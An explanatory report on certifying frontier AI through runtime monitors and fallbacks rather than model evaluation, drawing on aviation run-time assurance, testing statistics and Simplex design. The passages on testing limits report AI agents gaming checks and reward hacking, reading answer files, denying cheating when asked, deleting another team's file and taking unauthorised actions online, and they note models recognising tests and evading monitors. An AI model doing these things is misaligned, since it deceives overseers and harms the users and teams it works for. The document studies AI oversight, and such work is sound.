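# Could Regulators Certify Frontier AI by Its Runtime Monitors Instead of by Model Evaluation?

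## What it would mean to certify the monitor and not the model

Certification is an authority's finding that a product meets stated requirements for a stated use. Civil aviation depends on it. When an aircraft contains a component too complex to verify, aerospace engineers can use a technique called run-time assurance, in which they surround the component with a simple monitor and a safe fallback and base most of the safety argument on those two. General-purpose AI models are also too complex to verify, and some safety engineers have suggested putting similar guards around them. A regulator that built an approval scheme on this idea would mostly assess the monitor around a model and do little or no testing of the model itself.

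### What an aviation authority certifies

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes the purpose of safety certification as assuring society at large that deploying a system poses no unacceptable risk of harm. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. When a manufacturer applies to certify a new type of aircraft, the FAA consults it and sets the certification basis, which consists of the regulations that apply and any special conditions. The manufacturer then proposes a means of compliance, a plan for how the development of the aircraft and its systems will satisfy that basis. After that, it has to produce the evidence, such as tests, analyses, reviews and records of how its engineers worked.

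Under the United States Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019), the FAA's Administrator issues a type certificate on finding that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly, and meets the regulations and minimum standards. The certificate therefore records a judgement about evidence that the applicant must supply.

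The regulations for aircraft systems mostly state what a system must achieve and leave open how to show it. The FAA fills this gap with advisory circulars. Its circular on software, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), recognises an industry standard called DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one. A manufacturer that chooses this route must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), which adds that any alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and have the agency's approval. An applicant could therefore argue from a monitor instead of from the correctness of the complex part, but would still have to convince the authority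 that the result was as safe.

In aviation, the certificate goes to something large. Federal regulations define a "product" as an aircraft, an aircraft engine or a propeller, and call materials, parts, components, processes and appliances "articles" (eCFR, *Applicability and definitions*). The FAA can approve the design of some articles separately, for instance under a technical standard order, which sets a minimum performance standard for one kind of equipment. The statute also lets the FAA name appliances that need their own type certificate. Software has no such route. The FAA's circular covers it only as one aspect of certifying a product or authorising an article. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) simplifies the regulations slightly, saying that the FAA certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only in its role within a specific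 function of a specific airplane.

They explain this rule by saying that hazards lie in a system's surroundings. An autopilot program can't hurt anyone while it runs on an office computer, but it can kill people once it moves the control surfaces of an airliner, and how it might do so depends on the airliner, the sensors, the weather and the crew. Software still has to meet general quality standards, as the metal in a wing does, but meeting them isn't enough to make the system or the wing safe.

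An aviation authority therefore wouldn't certify a software monitor by itself either. "Certifying the monitor" is shorthand for approving a whole system, for a stated use, on an argument that rests mainly on the monitor and the fallback. For AI, the closest equivalent to the aircraft would be a deployed application, meaning a model together with its monitor, its fallback and the tools it can operate, doing a particular job for particular users. The model alone is more like an article. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that developers intend large general-purpose models as components in a wide range of applications, so whoever builds the application has to do much of the hazard analysis.

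### Rigour, credit and the safety case

Aviation authorities decide what evidence to require for each aircraft function by first considering what would happen if it failed. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) matches those classes to five design assurance levels, from A down to E, which specify how rigorously engineers must develop a function.

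| Level | Failure class | Effect of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the airplane |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin or significant extra workload for the crew, possibly with injuries |
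| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slight extra workload or some discomfort |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience at most |

Certifying software at a higher level takes more work. Rushby counts 66 objectives for level A, 65 for level B, 57 for level C and 28 for level D in DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. People independent of the development team must carry out some of these objectives. The level depends on the consequences of failure in a particular aircraft, not on the quality of the software. Functions that could cause loss of control of an airliner are level A because the result would be catastrophic. For a small uncrewed aircraft, the FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control.

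For monitors, certification credit means a reduction in the evidence that a regulator requires for one component because another component guards against its failure. Aviation engineers also use "credit" more broadly, for an authority's acceptance that a process or demonstration satisfies a requirement. Suppose that a navigation function built on machine learning could fly an airliner into a hill. On its own, it would need level A. Now add a separate monitor that detects every such error in time and switches to a simpler function that climbs away. The learned function can then cause at most an unplanned climb and some extra work for the crew, so the manufacturer might ask to develop it to level C or D. The credit is the gap between level A and the lower level that the authority agrees to.

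This arrangement moves much of the rigour to the monitor and the fallback. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of preliminary recommendations from NASA, Brat and Pai (2023) hold that the protective layer must be assured to a level that matches the severity of the worst effect it is meant to mitigate. In the navigation example, that means level A. The protective layer can also create hazards. Rushby gives the example of an automatic system that detects and suppresses fires in a cargo hold. The system removes one hazard, but the engineers must then ask what could stop it from working and what new hazards it brings to the aircraft.

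An applicant with an unusual design can explain why it is safe through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Rushby contrasts this with certification by standards, the usual method for aircraft software. A standard specifies what evidence the applicant must produce. The committee that wrote the standard discussed why that evidence would show safety, but in general nobody recorded the argument. Such standards reflect a great deal of accumulated experience, but they change slowly and may suit a novel system badly. A safety case makes the argument explicit and fits it to the system at hand, but loses some of the collective scrutiny behind a standard. Bloomfield and Rushby, who prefer the broader term "assurance case", want it to give separate judgements of how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that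 assessment. They regard complacency and confirmation bias as the method's main hazards, and they want its users to record each doubt in the case, then either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

A system built around a monitor is well suited to a safety case because it relies on an unusual argument. The applicant claims that the complex component's errors cannot get far enough to do harm, rather than that the component is correct.

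### Evaluating a model and guarding it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The usual methods of aircraft certification do not work for these models because the models acquire their abilities by learning from data. The FAA's roadmap, discussing learned components in general, explains that conventional assurance assumes a designer who can explain every aspect of a design and trace each detailed requirement back to a higher-level purpose. No designer chose the numerical weights of a large neural network one by one, so the weights cannot be traced back to a purpose in this way.

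In place of such an explanation, developers and outside testers rely largely on model evaluation, which means testing a model, usually before release, for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. A typical method is red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke the model into doing harm. Bloomfield and Rushby class red-teaming, random testing and robustness checks as black-box methods, which observe what a model does without an account of how it works. In late 2024 they judged that such methods deliver very low confidence. Their judgment is harsh partly because they apply the standard used for critical systems such as flight controls, which require orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday software.

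Certification also differs from evaluation in that it applies to a system in a stated use, while evaluation applies to a model, often before anyone has decided what the model will be used for. A regulator that moved from evaluating models to approving monitored systems would therefore change both what it approved and the kind of evidence it collected. Some of the apparent gain might come from having specified the use.

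Run-time assurance is an architecture in which a trusted monitor watches an untrusted component during operation and hands control to a trusted fallback when safety is at risk. A passenger lift is a familiar example. An electronic controller, which may run complicated software, drives the motor. A mechanical governor turns as the car moves and, if the car descends too fast, trips brakes that clamp onto the guide rails. The speed limit is the safe boundary, the governor is the monitor and the brakes are the fallback. Without reading the controller's code, an inspector can become confident that the car won't plunge down the shaft, because the governor responds to excess speed whatever the cause. The passengers may be stuck between floors, but this is acceptable because, as Brat and Pai note, a fallback may deliver a reduced service as long as it keeps the system safe. However, since the governor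 measures only speed, the inspector has learned nothing about whether the doors might open onto an empty shaft.

The lift works as an example because speed is easy to measure. More generally, Bloomfield and Rushby say a guard suits tasks where a result is difficult to produce but simpler to check. They think engineers need to consider highly assured guards, or independently developed second systems, for components that use machine learning, particularly foundation models (large, general-purpose models).

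### The proposal in two forms

"Certify the monitor instead of the model" can mean two different things, and an argument for one may not support the other.

In the strong form of monitor certification, the authority approves, for a stated use, the monitor, the fallback and how they connect to the model. It requires no evidence about the model itself.

In the weak form, the authority gives the monitor and the fallback certification credit for a stated use. It accepts less evidence about the model than it would otherwise require, but it still assesses the model and can refuse approval because of what it finds.

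Suppose a company has approval for a monitored system and replaces its model with a newer, more capable one. Under the strong form, the approval stands as long as the monitor, the fallback, the connections and the use remain the same. Under the weak form, the new model needs an assessment, though a lighter one than it would need without the monitor. The two forms also treat evaluation results differently. If an evaluation found something alarming, such as a tendency to deceive users, the finding could stop the approval under the weak form. It wouldn't affect the certificate under the strong form, because the safety case doesn't draw on evaluations, though the developer may still run them for its own reasons.

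Under the strong form, the safety case cannot assume anything about the model. It has to hold for any model that someone might connect, including one that fails in exactly the situations where the monitor fails and one whose outputs are suited to getting past the monitor. It also needs complete coverage, meaning that every consequential action the model takes passes through the monitor, because there is no evidence about the model to fall back on for actions that don't. Under the weak form, the safety case can include assumptions about the model, for example that unsafe outputs are rare or that the model does not try to evade checks. Each assumption needs evidence, and most of that evidence would have to come from model evaluation, so the weak form saves less work the more assumptions the safety case makes.

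The strong form is attractive because developers replace their models often and no one can fully explain how any of them works, whereas a monitor could in principle be small, stable and open to thorough inspection. The weak form would help a regulator less, but it requires a less ambitious argument.

ASTM International, a standards body, publishes an aviation standard on run-time assurance, F3269-21, that comes close to the strong form. As Brat and Pai describe it, the standard advocates run-time assurance for functions that have not gone through traditional development assurance, but warns designers not to use it to make up for a poorly designed function. Brat and Pai themselves decline to relieve the complex function of its assurance obligations. They reason that the applicant has to demonstrate safety for the integrated system, and that assuring the complex function is a further defence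 against hazardous interactions between the parts. Read literally, their position is stricter than even the weak form, because it does not reduce the duty to assess the component in return for monitoring. An AI regulator could likewise require monitors as an extra layer of protection but grant no credit for them, and model evaluation would then matter as much as it does now.

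## Why testing alone cannot show that a complex system is safe enough

A regulator that gave no credit for monitors would have to judge an AI model largely by testing it. Engineers of critical software ran into the limits of testing decades ago, when computers began to take over functions in aircraft and nuclear plants. Although a single test can reveal a failure, showing that a system almost never fails takes far more testing than most people expect.

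### The rule of three

If a system fails on each trial with a fixed probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) starts from this formula to analyze life-critical software, such as the programs that control aircraft or nuclear reactors.

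Suppose the system has passed all n trials, and a tester wants to know how large p could still be. By convention, the tester rules out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on the failure rate the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the system might still fail about 1% of the time.

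The rule works for hours of operation as well as for separate trials, because a system with a constant failure rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests, not that the tested system has a 95% chance of being this safe. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

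Civil aviation's target is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation, which Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* as probably the most frequently quoted requirement of this kind. The target is less strict than it looks, because they cite an estimate that a critical system meeting it would still have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. By the rule of three, showing 10^-9 per hour by testing alone would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous operation.

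Cars have a much less demanding benchmark, since human drivers kill people fairly often. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. A larger fleet would finish sooner, but developers change their software many times in such a period, and strictly speaking each change restarts the count.

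### Attempts to get around the numbers

Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour mission, which is about ten times stricter than 10^-9 per hour. One copy would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before failing. With ten thousand copies, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

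Another approach was to extrapolate. As testers find and fix bugs, a program fails less often, and a reliability growth model fits a curve to this trend to predict the failure rate of the latest version. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six versions. The fitted curve implied that engineers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach 10^-9 failures per hour, even if the program handled only one input a minute. Removing the last of them would take about 22 billion test inputs, or 42 years of testing at a thousand times normal speed. The other five programs would have needed between 19 and 66 years.

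Littlewood and Strigini attribute these diminishing returns to the order in which testers find bugs. Testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining bugs cause failures less often and fixing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards.

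Redundancy looked more promising, because engineers had long used duplicate hardware to guard against broken parts. In the software version, separate teams write three programs from one specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. If each program fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, then two fail together about three times in a trillion. At one execution a second, this gives about 10^-8 failures per hour. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10^-2 failures per hour. Testing can't settle the matter, because the joint failures testers would have to count are as rare as the system failures they hope to rule out. Littlewood and Strigini add a reason to expect joint failures even when separate teams write the programs. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, another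 is more likely to fail on it too.

They also asked what an observer should believe after a clean test, as distinct from which failure rates the test excludes. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours. An observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the higher figure before the test begins. Even a perfect record from the developer gives limited support for that belief. If a company's methods have produced ten ultra-reliable programs out of ten, and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that the eleventh falls short is still one in twelve.

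Aviation authorities responded by leaving software out of the numerical target. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the DO-178 standard specifies good engineering practice instead of a numerical requirement because its writers found no trustworthy way to estimate the probability of software errors at the required level. Littlewood and Strigini considered this an admission that certification would rest on an insufficient method. The safety record since then has been better than that criticism might suggest. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. They attribute the failures that did occur to the requirements themselves, as in the 737 MAX crashes, where the hazard of a single faulty sensor had not been addressed.

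That record is reassuring about aircraft software, but it took an enormous number of flying hours to accumulate. The practices behind it also depend on engineers who can trace and explain the design, which nobody can do for a large neural network. An AI regulator therefore could not get around the statistical problem by copying aviation's practices.

Computers have also become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that engineers can now simulate very long tests. It then matters more whether the simulated environment is accurate and whether the program that checks the results can recognise a wrong one. They also say that they never set a universal numerical limit on what testing can show, although some readers had assumed they did. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing is practical.

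### What tests of frontier models can resolve

For AI, no authority has chosen an equivalent of 10^-9. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) points out that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the main American risk framework defines acceptable risk as a number. AI trials are, however, easy to run in large numbers. Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions to attack AI models, launched a collection of safety test results called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. There it reports 8.5 million conversations with 147 models since September 2024. At that scale, the number of trials is often a smaller obstacle than it was for aircraft. But the rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that they are independent, and that someone notices every failure. Tests of frontier models often violate these assumptions.

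Levy and Perl, citing work by Stanovsky and colleagues, report that small changes of wording make leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20%. A thousand refusals of one phrasing, with no failures, put a tight bound on the failure rate for that phrasing but give much less information about the next one. Hostile users will also search for a phrasing that works. In Gray Swan's competition of November 2026, attackers broke through the safeguards of the most resistant of 24 models on 0.3% of attempts, and of the least resistant on 11.4%. By the rule of three, someone who tries 1,000 times at a 0.3% success rate has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if attempts are independent.

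Levy and Perl propose a statistical certificate to fill the gap in regulation. An authority would set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs. A testing tool would then make small random changes to sample inputs, fit a normal distribution to the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer, and estimate from it how often that confidence would cross a failure threshold. Because it assumes a normal distribution, the tool can estimate how often rare failures occur without observing any. For small networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, its estimates came within 1% of exact calculations. The assumption doesn't hold for every kind of input, though, and the method leaves out deliberate attacks, which are part of normal use for a public chatbot.

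Unlike flight software, a model may recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Models have advanced a great deal since then. These results don't prove that models behave better when they recognise a test. But if they do, repeating the test won't remove the bias, because it affects every trial.

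A model's behaviour can depend as much on the other agents around it as on the wording of its prompt. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments involved six frontier models and 20,111 agents, or copies of a model working on tasks. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. Testing agents one at a time would therefore badly underestimate how often they cheat in groups. The rule of three also assumes that runs are independent. Cheating that spreads between agents breaks that assumption, so a large number of runs may provide far less information than the rule implies.

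Instructions also affect how often a model cheats. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test of 22 models on 23 hacking exercises by the security company Dreadnode. Some models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answers from files belonging to the test system. Increasingly strict instructions not to cheat cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under the stricter instructions. The 1,518 runs amount to only 23 per model for each set of instructions. One model never cheated in its 23 runs under the original instructions, but that result is compatible with a cheating rate of up to 12%.

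*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) reports an even smaller experiment that raises the question of what counts as cheating. When told that the test would measure its chess ability, OpenAI's Astra model used a chess program in all 20 games. When the instructions defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, it used the program in none of five games. Five trials are too few for the 3/n approximation, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 45% on the rate of use. Still, the difference between the two results is large enough to suggest that the first partly reflected an ambiguity in the instructions.

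Testers also have to notice the cheating. Efroni (2026) observes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that detection usually relies on human inspection or a language model as judge, both of which can be unreliable. He therefore plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent exploits one. Kouremetis gives an idea of how much the auditing might matter. The US standards institute NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same set of exercises, about a hundredth of Dreadnode's rate under the original instructions. Differences between the models tested may explain part of the gap, but a regulator who had seen only the lower figure would have considered the problem negligible.

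Gray Swan's test of reward hacking shows roughly how precise such tests now are. It puts agents through 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a file that another team was still using. Among the 20 models, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences that large are plainly real, but differences at the low end are less clear. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

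The interval is about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce, and even 140 runs without any cheating would leave an upper bound of about 2% on the cheating rate. The test can distinguish a model that cheats constantly from one that cheats occasionally, but not a model that cheats once in 100 tasks from one that cheats once in 10,000. To show that an agent causes serious harm in fewer than one task in a million, a tester would need about 3 million runs without such harm, on tasks that resemble the agent's real work, and a reliable way to detect the harm.

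### What evaluators can reply

Evaluators can answer that they mostly try to find problems, and that a modest number of tests can be enough for this. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing this at least once in 100 independent runs is over 99%. A dangerous capability can take even less testing to find, since one success shows that the model has it.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks and caught all of them cheating. Most did not admit it when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes a British evaluation in which agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online. Even without a bound of one in a million, findings like these can justify delaying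 a release or adding a safeguard, and they may be reason enough for a law to require evaluations.

A negative test result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. If testers fail to get a model to help design a weapon, either the model can't or the testers didn't find the right instructions and tools. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly because what frontier systems can do depends on context, prompting, connected tools and interactions with other systems. A regulator can therefore reject a model because of what testers found, but can't infer from a clean report that serious failures are rare enough to approve it.

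### Whether a monitor escapes the limit

The arithmetic for testing a model also applies to a monitor tested as a black box. To show by testing alone that the monitor misses fewer than one in 10,000 unsafe cases, engineers would need to test it on about 30,000 of them, and it would have to catch every one. That test is large but feasible. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidance that barred anyone from assuming safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and they link this limit to the practice of adding separate safety mechanisms. A protection system acts only when something else has already gone wrong, so engineers can measure its failures per demand instead of per hour and may be able to set a much less strict target. How much less strict depends partly on whether the protection system and the system it guards tend to fail together.

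The test cases must also resemble the cases the monitor will have to handle in use. An AI model's unsafe outputs are harder to predict than the ways pressure might rise in a reactor, which engineers can work out from physics. A new model may produce kinds of unsafe output that no earlier test included, so a clean result with one model may not hold for its successor, as the strong form of monitor certification would require.

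Engineers can get past the statistical limit only with other kinds of evidence, which are easier to obtain for a simple monitor. They might read all of its code, check every possible input, or prove mathematically that it enforces the safe boundary. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions into separate, simple subsystems for this reason. A monitor with no design faults would not fail because of its design however long it ran, an assurance that counting failure-free hours can't provide.

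Even so, Littlewood and Strigini were cautious about proof. A proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. In 1993 they thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. By 2011 the tools had improved, but they complained that engineers still weren't collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. The aircraft accidents that Bloomfield and Rushby trace to bad requirements show the same weakness, since a flawless monitor that enforces the wrong boundary won't prevent the accident.

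How much a regulator must rely on testing an AI monitor depends on how the monitor is built. A rule that blocks any payment above a fixed sum is simple enough to inspect completely. A language model that judges whether another model's output is dangerous is itself a complex learned component. Its task is narrower than that of the model it monitors, but a regulator would still have to rely largely on testing it.

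## How run-time assurance works, step by step

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses a sorting example to show how engineers can safely use software they can't verify. In the example, they have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't do the same for a fast, complicated one. They run the fast program first, inside a small verified layer that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. The layer then checks in one pass whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead. Users always get a correctly sorted list, and Sha notes that the proof covers any new sorting component, even a person.

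Flight control is harder, because a command to raise the nose by two degrees has no right answer for a program to check it against. But engineers can often work out whether the command would leave the aircraft in a state that a simpler controller could handle. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might take the aircraft outside those states and accept every other command, even a poor one. Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and the design's use in aerospace to Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while a system was running.

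Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated new software, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the plane within conditions the secondary one can handle. Sha considers the secondary controller simple because engineers had used its control laws for more than 25 years and understood them well.

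*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the runtime layer of protection for vehicles and drones that use foundation models. In this design, these models help with perception and planning but don't control the vehicle directly.

### One control cycle

Consider a delivery drone that must stay out of the airspace around an airport. A neural network chooses its route, and engineers have drawn a virtual fence as the safe boundary. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), better known as F3269-21, divides such a system into five parts. Many times a second, the drone goes through a cycle like this:

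1. The Input Manager compares the sensor readings with one another and with what is physically possible. If the satellite receiver reports that the drone has jumped 200 metres in a tenth of a second, the reading must be wrong. The monitor and the fallback use only data that pass these checks.
2. The Complex Function, which is the standard's name for the monitored component, proposes a command. The neural network might propose flying north at 20 metres per second. It may use unchecked data, such as raw camera images.
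3. The Safety Monitor tests whether the drone is about to cross a limit. It can examine the drone's state, the network's behaviour or both.
4. The RTA Switch passes one command to the motors, either the network's or the fallback's, as the monitor directs.
5. The Recovery Function, the standard's name for the fallback, must have a command ready whenever the monitor selects it. On this drone, it brakes to a hover.

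These parts protect the drone only if the network can't disable them. Sha wants engineers to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple parts, that the simple parts run on time, and that they work despite every fault the engineers have assumed possible. If the network and the monitor shared a processor, for example, the network might use up the computing time the monitor needs.

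Engineers must also decide when the network gets control back. If the switch returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the network may repeat its mistake, and control can flip rapidly between the network and the fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes latching, in which the fallback keeps control until a separate condition holds, such as the end of a fixed period or a human operator's approval.

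In F3269-21, "coverage" means having both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the system safe in every condition in which the Complex Function will operate, according to Nagarajan and colleagues, who describe the drafting of the standard. Where either is missing, engineers must build it or forbid operation in that condition. A drone whose monitor checks every command would still lack coverage in a high wind if its fallback didn't work in one.

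Brat and Pai list five properties that the monitor, switch and fallback should have together. The right-hand column applies them to the drone.

| Property | Meaning | A design that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Easier to specify and validate than the system it observes, and less complex | A monitor that is a second neural network as large as the first |
| Benign | Does what its designers intended and nothing else, without harmful interference | A fallback that stops the drone in the path of another aircraft |
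| Realizable | Has a valid specification that engineers can implement correctly | A rule to intervene "before anything goes wrong" |
| Verifiable | Engineers can show with high assurance that it meets its specification | A monitor that keeps changing its own code in flight |
| Dependable | Has the qualities its use requires, such as reliability, availability and security | A monitor that stops working when the satellite signal drops out |

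### When the monitor has to act

The monitor must act before the drone reaches the fence. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no rule from states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but nobody could stop it in time. A state is safe only if the fallback can keep the system within its limits from that point on. Engineers set the monitor to trigger some distance inside the boundary of the safe states.

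Suppose the drone is flying straight at the fence at 20 metres per second. The system takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the fallback then slows the drone by 4 metres per second every second. For a speed v, a delay t and a braking rate a, the drone needs this much room:

v × t + v² ÷ (2a) = 20 × 0.2 + 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 4 + 50 = 54 metres

The monitor must trigger at least 54 metres before the fence. Because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, this minimum falls to 14.5 metres at 10 metres per second and rises to 208 metres at 40.

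This calculation assumes that the network holds the drone's speed steady during the delay. If the network instead accelerates towards the fence at 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs about 58 metres to stop. Under the strong form of monitor certification, which assumes nothing about the monitored component, the monitor would have to allow for this. It also has to allow for weather, since a tailwind that cuts the braking rate to 3 metres per second squared would increase the original stopping distance from 54 metres to about 71.

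Monitors also check at intervals, so the state can change between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common remedy of shrinking the region where the fallback takes no action by the most the state could change in one time step. A monitor that checks the drone's position ten times a second would need another 2 metres of margin. The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard told manufacturers to add up the delays from the sensors, the monitor's decision and the start of the recovery, plus the time the recovery takes.

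Even short delays can matter. A document from NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog, who worked on tests of a system that automatically pulls aircraft up before they hit the ground. When a pilot overrode the system in the wrong direction for 0.3 seconds, the aircraft lost hundreds of feet more altitude.

Engineers can calculate the safe states in advance for a drone that brakes in a straight line. For more complicated vehicles this is often impractical, so the monitor simulates the fallback during flight and triggers it when the simulated path comes too close to a limit. The simulation can be short if it ends in a condition that the vehicle can safely maintain. A drone can hover, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the prediction may become less accurate as the simulated path gets longer.

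An early trigger makes a miss less likely but causes more false alarms. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the consequences of an interruption. Hobbs and colleagues contrast a fighter aircraft, where an unnecessary intervention could disrupt a mission, with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because passengers can usually take the stairs.

### Filters that adjust the action

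A switch replaces the whole command, which can be abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues compare it to a car whose safety system can intervene only by braking as hard as possible. Their alternative is a filter that lets safe commands through and changes unsafe ones as little as it can.

Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the drone, write d for the distance to the fence and v for the speed towards it. If we ignore the delay, the barrier function is h = d − v²/8, and the drone can still stop in time as long as h is not negative. The filter limits how quickly h may fall and tightens the limit as h shrinks. A standard rule is dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a number the engineers choose. Among the commands that satisfy the rule, the filter selects the one closest to the network's proposal.

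With α set to 0.5 per second, a drone flying at 20 metres per second may accelerate towards the fence at no more than 0.1h − 4 metres per second squared. At 100 metres from the fence, h is 50, so the drone may still accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. At the same speed but 90 metres away, it may hold its speed but not increase it. Still at that speed, it must brake at half strength at 70 metres and at full strength at 50 metres. The filter intervenes earlier than a switch would, but more gently.

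Hobbs and colleagues consider this smoothness the main attraction of filters, though filters add complexity and require more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), however, lists chattering, or rapid back-and-forth changes in the command, among the drawbacks of safety filters. It favours Simplex for systems that have little computing power and must respond in real time.

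A filter also changes what engineers have to verify. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) worked out how to certify a neural network flight controller with a filter under the US military's airworthiness criteria. The filter lets engineers verify a simpler set of properties for the controller and the vehicle than the safety argument would otherwise need, though they must also verify the filter's own properties. In the two sections of the criteria that they analysed, Rowanhill and colleagues found two requirements that a complex network would struggle to meet directly. The filter could help with both. One of them was to eliminate hazards, and the filter helped only with the hazards that engineers had written into it as constraints.

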